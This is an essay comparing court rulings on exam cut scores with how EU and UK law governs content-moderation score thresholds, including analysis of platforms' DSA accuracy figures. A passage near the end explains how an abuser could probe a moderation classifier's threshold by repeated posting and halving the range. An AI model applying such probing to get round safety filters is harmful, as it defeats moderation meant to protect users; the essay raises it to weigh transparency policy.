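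The trial judge upheld the cut score as "readily justifiable". On appeal in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, Judge Mansmann (1999) held that this standard was too lenient. A cut score with such an unequal effect has to measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, and an expert's judgment alone can't establish that it does. SEPTA's studies showed that fitter officers made more arrests. But as one of its own statisticians had testified, a relationship like that can justify any cut score, because a higher one always gets better results. Mansmann sent the case back for evidence about those minimum qualifications.

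Three years later the same court upheld the 42.5 cutoff, by two votes to one, in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*. Judge Barry (2002) relied on a study of 12 job standards, on which people who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90% and people who failed it had rates of 5% to 20%. The women who sued had argued that a cut score isn't a minimum if some people who score below it can do the job. Barry took "minimum qualifications" to mean that a person is likely to be able to do the job. Judge McKee dissented, noting that SEPTA had hired one woman by mistake after she failed the run, and had later decorated her. Serving officers also regularly fell short of 42.5, with no demonstrable effect on public safety.

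The majority's definition is sensible, since almost any cut score excludes somebody who could have done the job. Its evidence is less convincing. Comparing everyone above a cut score with everyone below it shows that the test is related to the job, but the same comparison would seem to support nearly any cut score. On the invented platform, 71% of posts scoring above 0.7 break the rule, compared with 0.8% of those below. At 0.5 the shares are 45% and 0.4%, and at 0.9 they are 93.5% and 1.3%. A court that accepted such gaps as proof would have to uphold all three thresholds. SEPTA would have had a better case with results for people who ran the distance in, say, 12 and a half minutes.

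### A firefighters' exam in Chicago

Chicago's 1995 firefighter exam had a passing score of 65. After seeing the results, city officials decided to hire only from people who had scored at least 89. This left 1,782 candidates, according to Associated Press' *Judge* (2005). The EEOC survey reports that this pool had about 5.4 times as many white candidates as Black ones. The city admitted the disparity and defended 89 partly as a convenient way to manage the number of applicants.

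Judge Joan Gottschall ruled against the city in 2005. The expert who designed the exam had told officials that there was no statistical difference between scores within 13 points of each other. By that standard, an 88 was no different from a perfect 100. The expert had suggested hiring at random from everyone who passed, but the city used a cutoff of 89. Gottschall called it a "statistically meaningless bench mark" that gave no information about candidates' relative abilities. She also doubted that the exam measured the right skills, because its video section depended almost entirely on taking notes. The city had also shown that a fairer method was available by hiring at random from the remaining passers once it ran out of people above 89.

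The appeals were about whether the applicants had complained in time. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they could challenge each round of hiring from the list, even though it was too late to challenge the list itself. When the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Easterbrook (2011), in *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, explained that the legal question is whether an employer has justified each use of a cut score, not whether the score is lawful in the abstract. The city hadn't appealed the finding against 89, so that finding stood without review. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* records that in August 2011, 16 years after the exam, the trial court ordered jobs, back pay and seniority for 111 people.

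Easterbrook's point about use applies to harm scores. A threshold of 0.5 may be easy to justify for sending posts to a reviewer but very hard for removing them.

The random draw carries over less well. Suppose the invented platform has time to review 1,690 posts. If it picks them at random from the 3,560 that score 0.5 or more, it finds about 760 violations, compared with 1,200 if it works down from the top score. A post at 0.95 is more likely to break the rule than one at 0.55, whereas a few points made no detectable difference between Chicago's candidates.

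Title VII covers employment, so neither ruling helps somebody whose post a platform removes. Title VII helps challengers most by requiring an employer to justify a cutoff when there is a large gap between groups. The main European laws on platforms don't require a platform to justify its threshold because of such a gap.

### What the Digital Services Act provides

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most online services since February 2024 and places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

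**Statements of reasons.** Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the author why and whether it used automated means, but it need not disclose the score or the threshold. It must also send a record of the decision to a public database.

**Complaints.** Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about removals and about refusals to remove something they reported. The platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, so users in the EU can't be given the fully automated kind of appeal that the Al-Shifa user got. Qualified staff have to supervise the decisions, but they still judge the post and not the threshold.

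A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court settlement body certified under Article 21. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, these reports include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The largest platforms must give accuracy figures for each official EU language. This reporting requirement comes closer than any other DSA provision to requiring evidence about a threshold, but a platform can report its errors without revealing the threshold that produced them or explaining why it finds them acceptable.

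**Researcher access.** Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data for studying systemic risks, and lets regulators require a platform to explain how its algorithms work. A request could cover thresholds and score distributions, though a platform can object that disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier work that found substantial barriers to using Article 40.

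### The first standardised reports

Early DSA reports were hard to compare because each company used its own format and categories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. The largest platforms first had to use it for their reports on the second half of 2025, which were due in late February 2026. Trujillo and colleagues analysed these reports for the eight largest social media platforms.

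The table gives the overall figures that five of them reported for their automated systems. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows what share of the checked items must have been violations if a platform measured all its figures on the same sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
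| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

TikTok's row shows how the calculation works. For every 1,000 violations, its systems catch 938 and miss 62, and at 97.6% precision they also wrongly flag about 23 acceptable items. Those 85 errors are 8.2% of all items, so there must be about 1,037 items, of which 1,000 are violations. TikTok probably checked mostly posts that its systems had already picked out. If so, we can learn little from its recall about the violations they never detected.

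Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because the same steps give a total of about 690 items containing 1,000 violations. YouTube's figures suggest that a system that flagged nothing would have been almost exactly as accurate as its own, but its row is rough because YouTube supplied ranges instead of single figures. The samples differ too much for anyone to use the reports to decide which platform has the better classifier or the more defensible threshold.

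Meta emphasised precision in its account of its 2025 change. Facebook's row also shows that, by the company's own figures, its automated systems miss nearly half of violations. Without a comparable figure from before the change, it is impossible to tell whether the higher thresholds are responsible.

The breakdown by language is less complete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. These figures would not reveal a problem like the one Hartmann and colleagues found with posts that mention minorities, because the DSA requires error rates by language, not by the group a post is about.

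The public database should help outsiders check the platforms' reports. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the database and the reports now share categories, so mismatches will show up. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content, including removals, on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database contains about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it supposedly made almost all of them on the day the content appeared. Users therefore can't rely on these labels to find out whether a threshold decided their case.

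### What the settlement figures show

According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, the settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases over one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. This is good evidence that independent review is worth having. But people with a strong case are more likely to pursue it, so the figure doesn't mean that platforms get half their decisions wrong.

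On the invented platform, 29% of the posts flagged at a threshold of 0.7 are acceptable. If a fifth of the users who posted them dispute the decision, and 7.5% of the users who posted real violations do the same, there will be 98 justified complaints and 90 unjustified ones. A perfectly accurate settlement body would then overturn 52% of the disputed decisions.

Disputes could provide more evidence about thresholds if the platform recorded each post's score. On this platform, complaints about posts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 would succeed much more often than those about posts scoring above 0.9. A settlement body that saw this pattern could tell the platform that automatic removal starts too low, but it would need a great many cases. The eight platforms sent 630 million records to the database in half a year, but 1,800 disputes spread over several platforms, dozens of rules and 24 languages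 leave very few for any one threshold.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

In its 2023 report, written before the Online Safety Act became law, Ofcom observed that platforms had to decide what rates of false positives and false negatives to accept. The Act leaves that decision with them but adds some conditions. If a platform uses automated tools to look for illegal content, its terms of service have to explain what kind of tools they are, when it uses them and how they work. Users can complain if a tool leads to the removal of their post and they believe the platform used it in a way its terms don't allow. This goes a little further than an ordinary appeal because users can challenge how the platform uses its system. But the terms don't have to include a threshold, and if they describe the tools vaguely, users have little basis for a complaint.

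Ofcom's first codes of practice on illegal content, from December 2024, deal more directly with one kind of threshold, which is how similar an image must be to known child sexual abuse material to count as a match. They recommend that some services compare images with a database of this material, using software that also recognises slightly altered copies. The threshold should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, taking account of the risk on the service and the share of matches that turn out to be wrong. The codes set no number, and a service can meet its duties in another way if it keeps a record of what it did.

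Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act requires a platform to publish its thresholds or justify them publicly, but regulators can demand information about them under both laws. The EU requires platforms to publish more figures, while the UK code comes closer to specifying what a platform should consider when it sets a threshold.

### Whether publication would help evaders

A platform can object that publishing a threshold lets spammers and abusers learn how far they can go. This is less of a problem for exams, because candidates who know the pass mark still have to answer the questions and can't retake the exam many times in quick succession.

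The objection is stronger for scores than for thresholds. Knowing that a platform removes posts at 0.7 doesn't help an abuser who can't find out what a post scores, and one who can has little need for a published threshold. They can post something that scores 0.5, see whether it stays up, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven posts are enough to locate a threshold to within 0.01. Anyone with access to Perspective could have done this on a newsroom's comment section, perhaps starting with Coral's public default of 0.8.

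Honest authors need their scores too. A platform could limit the damage by disclosing a score only during an appeal, and only as "just above the threshold" or "far above it". For requests about weapons, even this may reveal too much, since a patient attacker could use each answer to improve the next attempt and only has to succeed once.

Platforms could instead disclose thresholds to auditors. The largest platforms must already undergo independent audits under the DSA, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. *First report of the Digital Services Committee on monitoring systemic risks online*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists these audits among the sources for the EU's first review of systemic risks. An auditor could check whether a threshold matches the company's records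 and produces the error rates the company reports. But the platform pays the auditor, and an audit can't determine whether missing harmful content is three times as bad as wrongly removing harmless content.

Publishing a range is a poor compromise. If the invented platform discloses only that its threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and posts are spread evenly within each band, the share of flagged posts that are acceptable could be anywhere from 22% to 47%. An abuser would learn to stay below 0.6, and a challenger still couldn't tell how often the platform makes mistakes.

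The best reply is to publish the procedure and the error rates. An abuser gains almost nothing from learning that 29% of flagged posts are acceptable, that the rate is higher in Maltese, or that a manager chose the threshold because reviewers were overloaded. This information is more useful to a challenger than the threshold itself. Chicago's applicants knew about the cut-off of 89 by January 1996, but their lawyer had to obtain the exam results from the city before a consultant could show how the cut-off affected Black candidates. At trial, the most damaging evidence against the cut-off was the advice of the city's own expert.
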